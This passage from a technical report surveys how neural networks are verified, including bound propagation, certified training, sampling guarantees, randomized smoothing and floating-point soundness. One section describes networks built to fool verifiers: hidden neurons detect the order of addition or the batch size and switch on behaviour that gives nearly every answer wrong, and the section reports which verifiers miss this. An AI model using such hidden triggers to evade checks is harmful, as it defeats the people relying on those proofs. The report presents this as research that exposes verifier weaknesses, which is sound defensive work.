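The excess width of intervals, which the previous section showed for two layers, compounds with depth. If a network applies the layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) ten times in a row, the true range of each value becomes 32 times as wide as at the start and the calculated one 1,024 times as wide, even without any ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule: over k layers, interval widths grow in proportion to ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the weight table with all its minus signs removed. (The spectral radius measures how strongly repeated multiplication by a table stretches a list of numbers.)

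CROWN's lines avoid this error, but they still leave a gap at every unstable ReLU. Looser limits on one layer also force the verifier to treat more neurons in the next layer as unstable, and each of those adds another gap.

Better lines can't close all of these gaps. In the previous section's worked example, the best separate lines gave a limit of 3, although the true maximum is 2. Both ReLUs return 1 at the input (1, 0), but any method that limits each neuron separately can't rule out that both return 1.5, so it has to allow an output of 3 however much computation it uses. Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier. Joint limits and splitting can get past it, but both take more computation as the number of unstable neurons rises.

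### Attention

Attention makes transformers harder to verify. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates a score for each pair of patches by multiplying numbers computed from one by numbers computed from the other. A softmax function then uses exponentials and division to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies these weights by further numbers computed from the patches.

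Both factors in such a product can vary within the input region. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear upper and lower limits on xy still allow anything from −1 to 1 at the point (0, 0), where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces the widest gap to a quarter, but no finite number of cuts removes it. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, so branch and bound always finishes on ReLU networks given enough time, but that argument doesn't carry over to transformers.

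The transformer benchmark uses two unusually simple networks for this reason. One has two layers and divides each image into four patches, giving 16 pairs, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches, giving 256 pairs. Both have three attention heads per layer. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, has 196 patches and more than 38,000 pairs. The networks also use batch normalisation, which after training only rescales by fixed numbers, instead of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the current input. They classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly, so even a high solve rate on this benchmark would not show that verifiers can handle an accurate transformer.

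### Graphics memory

A verifier has to store much more than the network. For VGG-16, a full table with one coefficient for each pair of neuron and input value would have 2 trillion entries. At four bytes per entry, the table would take about 8 terabytes, 100 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics card. Verifiers avoid building such tables by leaving out the zeros and by working through the neurons in groups.

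Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the problem by dividing the work between two graphics cards, with techniques used to train very large models. Their first method, tensor parallelism, gives each card half the calculation in each layer. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to reduce traffic between the cards, the program used intervals instead of lines for some hidden neurons. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, this shifted the lower limits by less than a millionth with two layers, 5.6 with four and 792 with six. The limits were still valid, but those for the six-layer network would be almost useless in a proof.

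In the second method, fully sharded data parallelism, each card stores half of every weight table. The program assembles the full table for one layer at a time, uses it, and then frees the memory. The limits are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single card. Peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%.

Those savings disappeared during branch and bound, because the weights took up very little of the memory. One digit classifier had 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes α took about 1.5 gigabytes, since the verifier kept separate slopes for each neuron in thousands of cases at once. Dividing the weights between two cards slightly increased the memory each card needed. The larger of the two vision transformers in the competition had 0.3 megabytes of weights and took about a gigabyte per card. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network, for which α-CROWN proved a property without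 any splitting, but saved no memory there either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between the cards.

### Running an analysis on VGG-16

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues presented Scepter, a system that speeds up existing bound calculations such as DeepPoly. Like CROWN, DeepPoly bounds each neuron's output with lines and substitutes backwards through the layers. Where the zeros fall in its coefficient tables usually depends only on how the layers connect, not on the weights or the image. General programs work out this structure again during every analysis, which often leaves the graphics card idle. Scepter works it out once per architecture and generates a program that developers can reuse for other weights and regions.

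In exact arithmetic, the generated program gives the same bounds as the general one, so Scepter makes DeepPoly faster but not more precise. On average, Scepter ran 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds. Earlier DeepPoly programs finished on networks of up to 968,000 neurons in these tests. Scepter took 190 seconds per image on ResNet50, which has 2.9 million neurons, and 909 seconds on VGG-16. Plain interval arithmetic took 2.4 seconds on VGG-16, but its bounds are much looser.

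The regions in these two runs were tiny. Singh and colleagues used ε = 0.00004 for ResNet50 and ε = 0.000075 for VGG-16. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, the larger value is about a fiftieth of one step in an ordinary image file. Changing any pixel by a full step would go outside the region, so the original image is the only such file inside it.

A completed analysis also may not prove the property. DeepPoly returns limits even when they are too loose for a proof, so a run can finish with the result "unknown". Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" networks, but they report running times without a count of proved properties. They also tried α,β-CROWN, which ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. These results show that a line-based analysis of a network this size now fits on one graphics card, but they are not evidence that VGG-16 is robust to any visible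 change.

Scepter's clearest gain in proofs was on a drone controller with 275 parameters and six inputs. With input splitting, Scepter proved all 80 stability properties in under 19 seconds each, while the same procedure with auto_LiRPA proved only 12 within 25 seconds. Input splitting repeats the calculation for millions of small regions, so a faster calculation allows more proofs in the same time. On VGG-16, a single calculation took 15 minutes, which leaves little time to repeat it for many regions.

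### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program calculates upper and lower limits on each class's score over a whole region around each example. It then adjusts the weights so that the correct class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit. This tends to produce networks with fewer unstable neurons and tighter limits.

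Certified training can make a network much faster to analyse. Singh and colleagues analysed two copies of ResNet18, each with 558,080 neurons, using a method that calculates lines only for unstable neurons. The copy with certified training took 0.15 seconds per image. The other copy, trained on adversarial examples, took 5 seconds, although its ε was 25 times smaller.

Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with recent certified methods. The table, from Ladner and colleagues' report, gives each network's ordinary accuracy and its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a proof of local robustness. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

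| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

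CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and networks with ordinary training have long exceeded 95% accuracy on it. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by more than 35 at ε = 8/255, which is only 3% of the brightness range. A hospital that accepted a similar loss of accuracy would get more wrong answers on ordinary scans in exchange for proofs about small changes to them. That could make sense if small changes often caused errors, but the failures between hospitals described in the first section mostly involve larger differences.

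The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If the property held for all of those images, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. More time per image might settle the question, but the 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 queries had already used more than 800 hours of computation.

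### Networks for hospitals and cars

Some medical networks have no more parameters than those in the competition. DenseNet-121, often used in chest X-ray research, has about 8 million, far fewer than VGG-16. Newer models are much larger. Google's MedGemma, which developers can adapt to read medical images and text, comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Nvidia's open driving model Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion, roughly 130,000 times as many as the larger transformer in VNN-COMP. Manufacturers seldom publish parameter counts for their products, so openly released models give only a rough idea of the size of the networks used in hospitals and cars.

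The benchmarks' inputs are also much smaller than camera frames or CT scans. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks have 3,072 input values. A colour camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million, and a CT scan with 200 slices of 512 by 512 pixels has 52 million. Developers often shrink images before feeding them to a network, but this can remove a small lesion or a distant pedestrian.

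More memory and faster programs will let verifiers finish their calculations on larger networks, as Scepter did on VGG-16, but won't tighten the limits they calculate. A proof for a large camera or scan network at a useful ε also needs better approximations or a network trained for verification. For now, full proofs are most realistic for networks with few inputs, such as controllers that receive distances and speeds, and for small image classifiers whose developers accept some loss of accuracy.

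## What can be claimed when a proof is out of reach?

A developer whose network is too large to verify can still test it by running it many times. This usually gives a probabilistic guarantee that, with stated confidence, the property being tested holds for all but a stated fraction of inputs from a stated distribution. The number of unstable neurons doesn't affect how long a run takes, so these methods work on networks that exhaust a verifier's memory.

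### Conformal reachability

Conformal reachability estimates the set of outputs that a network can produce for a region, then checks whether any output in that set breaks the property. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a version that uses a surrogate, a simpler function g that imitates the network f. The method has four steps:

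1. Calculate the set S of all outputs that g can produce in the region.
2. Draw m random inputs from the region and measure the error |f(x) − g(x)| on each.
3. Sort the errors and choose one at or near the top, e.
4. Enlarge S by e in every direction.

If the network has one output and S runs from a to b, the enlarged set runs from a − e to b + e. If the network has many outputs, the program scales each output's error and keeps the largest, so each input has a single number that covers all the outputs.

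The network from the worked proof in the fourth section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, is a good test of the method. The function g = x₁ + 0.5 has outputs between −0.5 and 1.5. For inputs drawn uniformly from the box, the error is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The largest of several thousand sampled errors will be just under 0.5, so the enlarged set ends just under 2. The method can therefore report that y ≤ 2.5 holds, without any splitting. But it would also report that y < 2 holds, which is false because the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2. Random samples almost never include an input that gives 2, because all such inputs lie on the edge x₁ = 1.

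The surrogate has to be accurate, or the enlarged set will be too big to prove anything. Earlier work trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate and calculated its output set with the verifier NNV, which ran out of time or memory when many pixels varied. Hashemi and colleagues avoid both steps. Their surrogate runs f itself, then moves the result to the nearest point of the smallest convex shape that contains a few thousand earlier outputs. That shape is the surrogate's output set.

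### How many samples the guarantee needs

The guarantee has two percentages, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs, under the sampling distribution, whose outputs fall inside the enlarged set. Confidence is the probability that the random draw of m inputs produced a set with at least that coverage.

Suppose a developer wants 99.9% for both. Let q be the error that 99.9% of inputs stay below. The enlarged set can have too little coverage only if e is smaller than q. If e is the largest of the m errors, this happens only when every sampled error is below q, which has probability 0.999ᵐ. The developer therefore needs

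0.999ᵐ ≤ 0.001, or m ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,904.3,

which means 6,905 samples. This is the 3/n rule with 6.9 in place of 3, because the confidence is 99.9% instead of 95%.

If e is the second-largest error, it falls below q when at most one of the m errors reaches q. The condition becomes

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹ ≤ 0.001.

At m = 9,229 the left side is 0.0010003, which is just too large, and at m = 9,230 it is 0.0009994, which is small enough. The extra 2,325 samples prevent a single extreme error from determining the size of the whole output set.

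Hashemi and colleagues checked the method on an artificial network with 60 hidden layers. They used 200,000 samples and the third-largest error, and aimed for at most 100 outputs per million to fall outside the set. In a million new runs, 12 outputs fell outside it. On average, one would expect about 15, since about 3 in 200,000 new errors should exceed the third-largest of 200,000 old ones.

### Three properties of an object detector

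In September 2026, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues added conformal reachability to the latest version of NNV (*NNV3*, 2026). They tested it on TinyYOLO, the small object detector from VNN-COMP's YOLO benchmark, using three of the benchmark's 72 properties, chosen at random, with ε = 1/255. For each property they drew 9,230 samples, the number derived above. All three properties held at 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, in 132, 112 and 111 seconds. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility, and three properties are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

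Full proofs are also possible on this detector, and a developer who can get one has no reason to settle for 99.9%. Kaulen and colleagues report that, in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 properties and NeuralSAT proved 52.

If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy a single property, they give the same coverage and confidence for that property without a surrogate. Computing the output set is worth the extra work when an engineer wants to check several properties against it or pass it to another stage of the system. It also gives a stricter test, because the enlarged set may contain forbidden outputs even when none of the samples produced one.

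Both approaches reveal little about the worst input in the region, because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out. Suppose a detector's score depended equally on all 8,112 values of a 52-by-52 colour image. Changing every value by ε in the harmful direction would shift the score by 8,112 units of ε. Independent random changes of up to ε would typically shift it by about 52 units, and the largest shift in 9,230 samples would be about 200. The samples therefore show that the detector tolerates faint random noise, a much weaker result than local robustness.

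### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every input near a given image, but for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes over all possible noise, and p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

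R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The winning class loses votes fastest if a flat boundary separates its copies from the rest and the image moves straight towards that boundary. If a share p of the copies is on the winning side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Once the image has moved that far, half the copies are on each side of the boundary, so the winning class's share has fallen to 50%.

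With σ = 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4 of a brightness step (1/255). Brightening the whole image by one step is a change of size 1.52, far outside the radius. But the same radius allows a single value to change by 148 steps, so the guarantee suits small specks much better than changes in lighting.

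The program cannot test every possible noise pattern, so it estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, which gives R ≈ 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the limit is 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.8σ. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the radius by only about half.

### What smoothing achieves and what it costs

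*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster approximation of ordinary smoothing and compares the two. The table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius, for σ = 0.5. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Method | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | Seconds per image |
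|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Counting votes, no noise in training | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Counting votes, noise in training | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Approximation, no noise in training | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | Counting votes, no noise in training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | Counting votes, noise in training | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
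| ImageNet | Approximation, no noise in training | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 10.8 |

The formula for R is valid for any network, but a network that was not trained on noisy images classifies them almost at random. Smoothing therefore usually requires retraining with noisy images, which can lower accuracy on clean ones.

The approximation runs the network once, treats its response to noise as linear, and draws votes from a simple probability distribution fitted to the result. Its confidence limit covers the randomness of those draws but not the error in the fitted distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as the network's scores vary less, but they do not subtract it from the radius. The CIFAR-10 results suggest the error can be large. For networks trained without noise, counting real votes gave 8.4% at radius zero and the approximation gave 85.4%, but the two figures should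 be close if both describe the same smoothed classifier. The approximation's results are therefore not equivalent to ordinary smoothing guarantees.

The product also has to use the smoothed classifier, since the guarantee does not apply to the original network. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an image takes 123.5 seconds, or about 1.2 milliseconds per copy. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves time for about 27 copies per frame, and even 27 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.75σ. Small computers are far slower. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network.

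*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing can certify an image that is not robust. It puts the usual rate of such errors below 0.1% but calls even that too high where a guarantee must be absolute. It proposes large networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change as the image changes. The gap between the top two scores then gives a safe radius without any sampling, but developers have to design and train the network with this limit from the start.

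Segmentation increases the risk of statistical error, because smoothing certifies each pixel separately and the error probabilities add up. With a 0.1% chance of error per pixel, the simplest bound on the total reaches 100% after 1,000 pixels. Programs correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pixel, which leaves many pixels uncertified. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, Hashemi and colleagues compared two smoothing methods with conformal reachability at a radius of 0.82. The smoothing methods left 39% and 28% of pixels uncertified, and the conformal method left less than 0.1%.

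However, the conformal result covers 99% of images drawn uniformly from within the radius, whereas smoothing covers every image there. Each Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values. A random image within that radius typically differs from the original by less than a tenth of a brightness step per value, so it is not surprising that almost every pixel kept its label. (Hashemi and colleagues also applied the conformal method to lung and retinal images.)

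### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Sometimes a developer already knows that a network can fail and wants to know how often. The obvious estimate is the share of N random inputs on which it fails. If the true probability is P, the number of failures averages NP and varies by about √(NP), so the relative error is about 1/√(NP). An error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, that takes about 10 million runs (*SCARCE*, 2026).

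Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and correcting for the change. If p(x) is the probability density of an input in use and q(x) its density in the test, the estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the inputs xᵢ that fail.

Suppose a car brakes too late whenever a sensor's error exceeds +4 standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, the probability of such an error is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability to within 10%. If the tester draws errors from a normal distribution centred on +4, half the runs fail, and each failure gets a small weight (e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, for an error of exactly +4). About 450 runs then give the same precision.

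The method can go badly wrong if the tester overlooks a type of failure. If the car also fails when the error is below −4, errors drawn around +4 would almost never fall in that range, so the estimate would be half the true probability and the results would not reveal the mistake. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes this weakness and tries to reduce it by choosing test inputs in a transformed space where separate types of failure lie closer together. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee for a finite number of samples, with an error limit and a confidence level, but still assumes that the tester has the right distribution p.

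Multilevel splitting approaches the failure in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define a score s(x) that is zero or more when the property fails, and a rising series of levels L₁, L₂, …, ending at zero. The failure probability is then a product:

P = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given that s has reached the level before it).

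The program starts with 10,000 random inputs and sets the first level so that a tenth of them reach it. It discards the rest, copies the remaining inputs until it has 10,000 again, and randomly changes each copy without letting it fall below the level. Then it sets the next level in the same way. Ten of these stages give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, although the program never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten.

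Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled all 500 of its properties and found 172 violated. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight of the violations. Splitting found all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. It also ran on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

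Splitting depends on the score rising gradually towards a failure, so that the surviving inputs lead to it. It could miss an isolated counterexample, like those planted in *SoundnessBench*, because the score doesn't rise gradually around it. If a property holds, the stages would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. They acknowledge that counterexamples may still exist in a set whose probability is below that minimum.

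Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that their companies already use similar methods on driving systems, and that the main limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. A car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the tester adds noise to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Ordinary sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the collision rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. A reinforcement learning program that searched for harmful noise caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but most of these collisions followed one pattern. A generative model trained on the most dangerous runs caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but under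 more likely and more varied noise. In four of those nine, no truck could have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

These percentages measure how well each program finds collisions. Warner and colleagues do not report an estimate of how often the truck would crash, which would require weighting each run by p/q. That estimate would also depend on their noise model, which they chose as an upper limit on sensor error and did not base on measurements of a real sensor.

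### Combining sampling with proof

Verification can combine proof with sampling. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposed using bounds to rule out the parts of the input space where no failure can occur, then using importance sampling on the rest. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to check whether a network keeps its answer with at least a given probability under random noise. If the bounds settle enough of the cases, the program can stop without settling the rest. It estimates the probability of each case by sampling, so its result still comes with a confidence level.

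The combination removes one weakness of sampling, since a proved part of the region cannot contain a rare failure that the samples missed. It also needs bounds tight enough to settle a useful share of the region, which brings back some of the difficulties verifiers have with large networks.

### What the remaining 0.1% can contain

A corner case is rare by definition, so a guarantee that allows rare exceptions may allow the failure the developer was looking for. If one patient in a thousand has a metal implant, a network could misread every one of those patients' scans and still satisfy a 99.9% guarantee over all patients. The percentage is also meaningless without the sampling distribution. For example, if the samples are made by adding uniform noise to one photograph, the guarantee does not cover images of the same scene in fog.

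Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show how hard it is to close this gap with more samples. They study systems that change over time, such as a robot arm controlled by a neural network, and ask how many random runs it takes to map the whole set of possible end states. An estimate can cover nearly all the probability and still miss end states far from any it found. For every possible end state to lie within a distance r of the estimate, the number of runs has to grow roughly as (1/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of variables that describe the system. If r is a tenth of the size of the starting set, their lower bound for the hardest systems is about 10,000 runs with five variables and 3 × 10¹⁴ with twenty, before accounting for how the motion spreads the states apart. The bound applies to independent random samples. In experiments, a targeted search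 needed fewer runs, but the number still grew quickly with n.

Webb and colleagues reply that most applications have an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the failure probability is below it. Mangal and colleagues add that real inputs mostly come from nature rather than from an attacker, which makes the worst case the wrong standard. Many safety targets are in fact limits on how often failures occur. The comparison with human drivers in the first section uses deaths per mile, and hospitals judge a test by the share of cases it misses. A proof that no pixel change of 1/255 alters an answer doesn't provide either figure.

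The reply is sound when the samples come from the conditions of use and the permitted failure rate is low enough. The guarantees above usually meet neither condition. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so 99.9% coverage would permit 108 exceptions an hour. Lowering the permitted rate to one in a billion at the same confidence requires 6.9 billion samples without a failure, which takes 80 days of computing at a millisecond per sample. This is feasible in a simulator, but the result then depends on whether the simulator generates rare conditions as often as they occur in reality.

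Developers can separately sample each condition they can name. For patients with implants, showing with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 6,905 scans without an error, which a hospital might need years to collect. This method does not help with conditions nobody has thought to list.

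## Can a verifier's answer be wrong?

A sound verifier never answers "holds" when a property is false, but the property usually describes an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. The network in a scanner or a car rounds its results, may store its weights with fewer digits than the training program used, and runs on hardware that can add numbers in a different order. A property proved for the ideal network can therefore be false for the one in the device. A bug in the verifier can also make the proof itself wrong.

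### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer kept only three decimal digits. Between 1,000 and 10,000, it could store only multiples of 10 and would round any other number to the nearest multiple. Now suppose a network calculates the score for "tumour" as 4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 − 1,000, while the score for "healthy" is 5.

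Adding from left to right gives running totals of 8, 10, 1,010 and 10, all exact, and the network outputs "tumour". If the computer starts with 1,000 instead, adding 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. The other 4 and the 2 are also lost to rounding, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0 and the network outputs "healthy".

Real computers keep more digits, with 24 binary digits in single precision, so neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart. Rounding therefore normally changes the answer only when two classes almost tie. The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and can vary from run to run.

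*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for whatever the deployed network computes. The paper proves that a theoretically sound verifier isn't necessarily practically sound. A proof about the exact network can still apply to the deployed one if the margin is wide enough. For example, if the proof shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can shift each score by at most 0.0001, the correct class also leads on the device. But local robustness requires only a lead above zero, and a standard proof doesn't bound the device's rounding error.

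The verified network can also differ from the deployed one before any arithmetic starts. Developers usually export a network from the training program to an ONNX file for the verifier. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, warn that the exported version may treat image borders or preprocessing differently, in which case the proof doesn't cover the deployed network.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

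Szász and colleagues used the order of addition to build an attack. They took a handwritten-digit classifier and added neurons that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. The detector that is hardest to catch adds 512 ones, a number ω so large that ω + 1 rounds back to ω, and then −ω. If the ones come first, the result is 512. If ω comes first, the result is 0, which switches on a hidden part of the network that makes nearly every answer wrong.

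A simpler version's hidden behaviour depended on the batch size. On one graphics card with the PyTorch library, this network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. A hospital could test such a network in batches, find nothing wrong, and then get wrong answers for nearly every patient when it ran their images one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups. All ten set-ups caught the easiest detector of the order of arithmetic operations, and four caught a harder one. None caught the hardest order detector or a detector that responds to a change in numerical precision. The hardest order detector never fired in the eight computing environments they tested, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it because nobody can list every order that a complex system might use.

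Earlier attacks had exploited narrower weaknesses. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that triggers numerical errors in the optimisation programs some verifiers use, and it still fooled three of the eight set-ups that could run it. Jia and Rinard exploited cases where the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

The networks that Szász, Zombori and their colleagues built matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier, because someone has to tamper with a network to hide such behaviour in it. Jia and Rinard also searched for inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims about an unaltered network. None of these attacks shows how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network, because the researchers deliberately looked for failures.

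### What outward rounding guarantees

A verifier can guard against rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives an interval from 1,000 to 1,010. After the remaining steps, the interval runs from 0 to 30, which includes the true result, 10.

Outward rounding always keeps the exact result inside the interval, whatever order the verifier uses, but the interval may not include the result that another computer gets. If the verifier adds 4, 4 and 2 first, every step is exact and its interval contains only 10, while a device that starts with 1,000 gets 0, which is outside that interval.

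The limits do cover the device if it always uses one known order, precision and rounding rule, and the verifier follows them exactly. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the one that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible solution. Speed is another obstacle. The fastest verifiers use graphics cards, but PyRAT's developers, for example, promise floating-point soundness only for runs on ordinary processors.

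### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

Rounding affected the results of VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not when the organisers reran them on another. They had not noticed this in earlier competitions, and responded by publishing two sets of results, one that accepted only exact violations and one that also accepted outputs within a millionth of a violation. The table gives the number of wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track under each rule.

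| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The counts rise because the tolerance allows more counterexamples, each of which can contradict another tool's "holds". Much of the increase reflects real errors. On SoundnessBench, where every region contains a planted counterexample, NeuralSAT answered "holds" 12 times and CORA 18 times. These numbers exactly match the two tools' increases, and all 30 answers earned points under the strict rule.

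NNV's 19 errors were all on the CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers. It answered "holds" for 190 of the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so their answers must have conflicted on at least 19 queries.

SobolBox had the most errors because it answers "holds" without a proof when its search finds no violation, even if one exists. On the 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, SobolBox answered "holds" 795 times under the strict rule, but α,β-CROWN settled every query and found that only 433 properties held. At least 362 of SobolBox's "holds" answers were therefore wrong.

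Ladner and colleagues point out that adding a tolerance to a property's limits changes the property being checked. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the looser version, and both would count as correct. The stricter checks they introduced in 2026 remove most of these conflicts, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software and processor that the organisers use.

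### Penalties and tests with known answers

The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer discourages guessing, since a right answer earns only 10. If a tool guesses "holds" and is wrong with probability q, it gains 10(1 − q) − 150q points on average. This is positive only when q is below 1/16, so a tool must be right about 94% of the time to gain from guessing. However, a tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores zero there, which limits the penalty's effect. SobolBox's total on one benchmark was −4,850 points, so further errors would not have lowered its score.

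The penalty also applies only if at least one tool finds a counterexample; otherwise, a false "holds" earns 10 points. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the SAT ReLU benchmark to avoid this problem. Manino knew which of its logical formulas had a solution, and therefore the correct answer to every query. SobolBox got 33 queries wrong in 2025. The benchmark's small artificial networks can expose bugs in a verifier's logic, but they test little of the code that handles large image classifiers.

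In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers and nnenum gave 58, mostly on the sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN gave one and Vibecheck gave none. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof could lead a developer to trust an unsafe network.

### Proofs that another program can check

To make "holds" as easy to check as a counterexample, some verifiers also write a proof that a second, much simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes these proofs for the verifier Marabou. Each proof is the tree of cases from the search, with a short argument for each case based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear constraints.

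For example, in the network from the worked proof in the fourth section, y = 2x₁ when both neurons are on. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need 2x₁ > 2.5, but the input region requires x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The verifier only has to record the multiplier 2 for this case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker multiplies and adds the inequalities, checks that the result is a contradiction, and confirms that the cases cover the whole region. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

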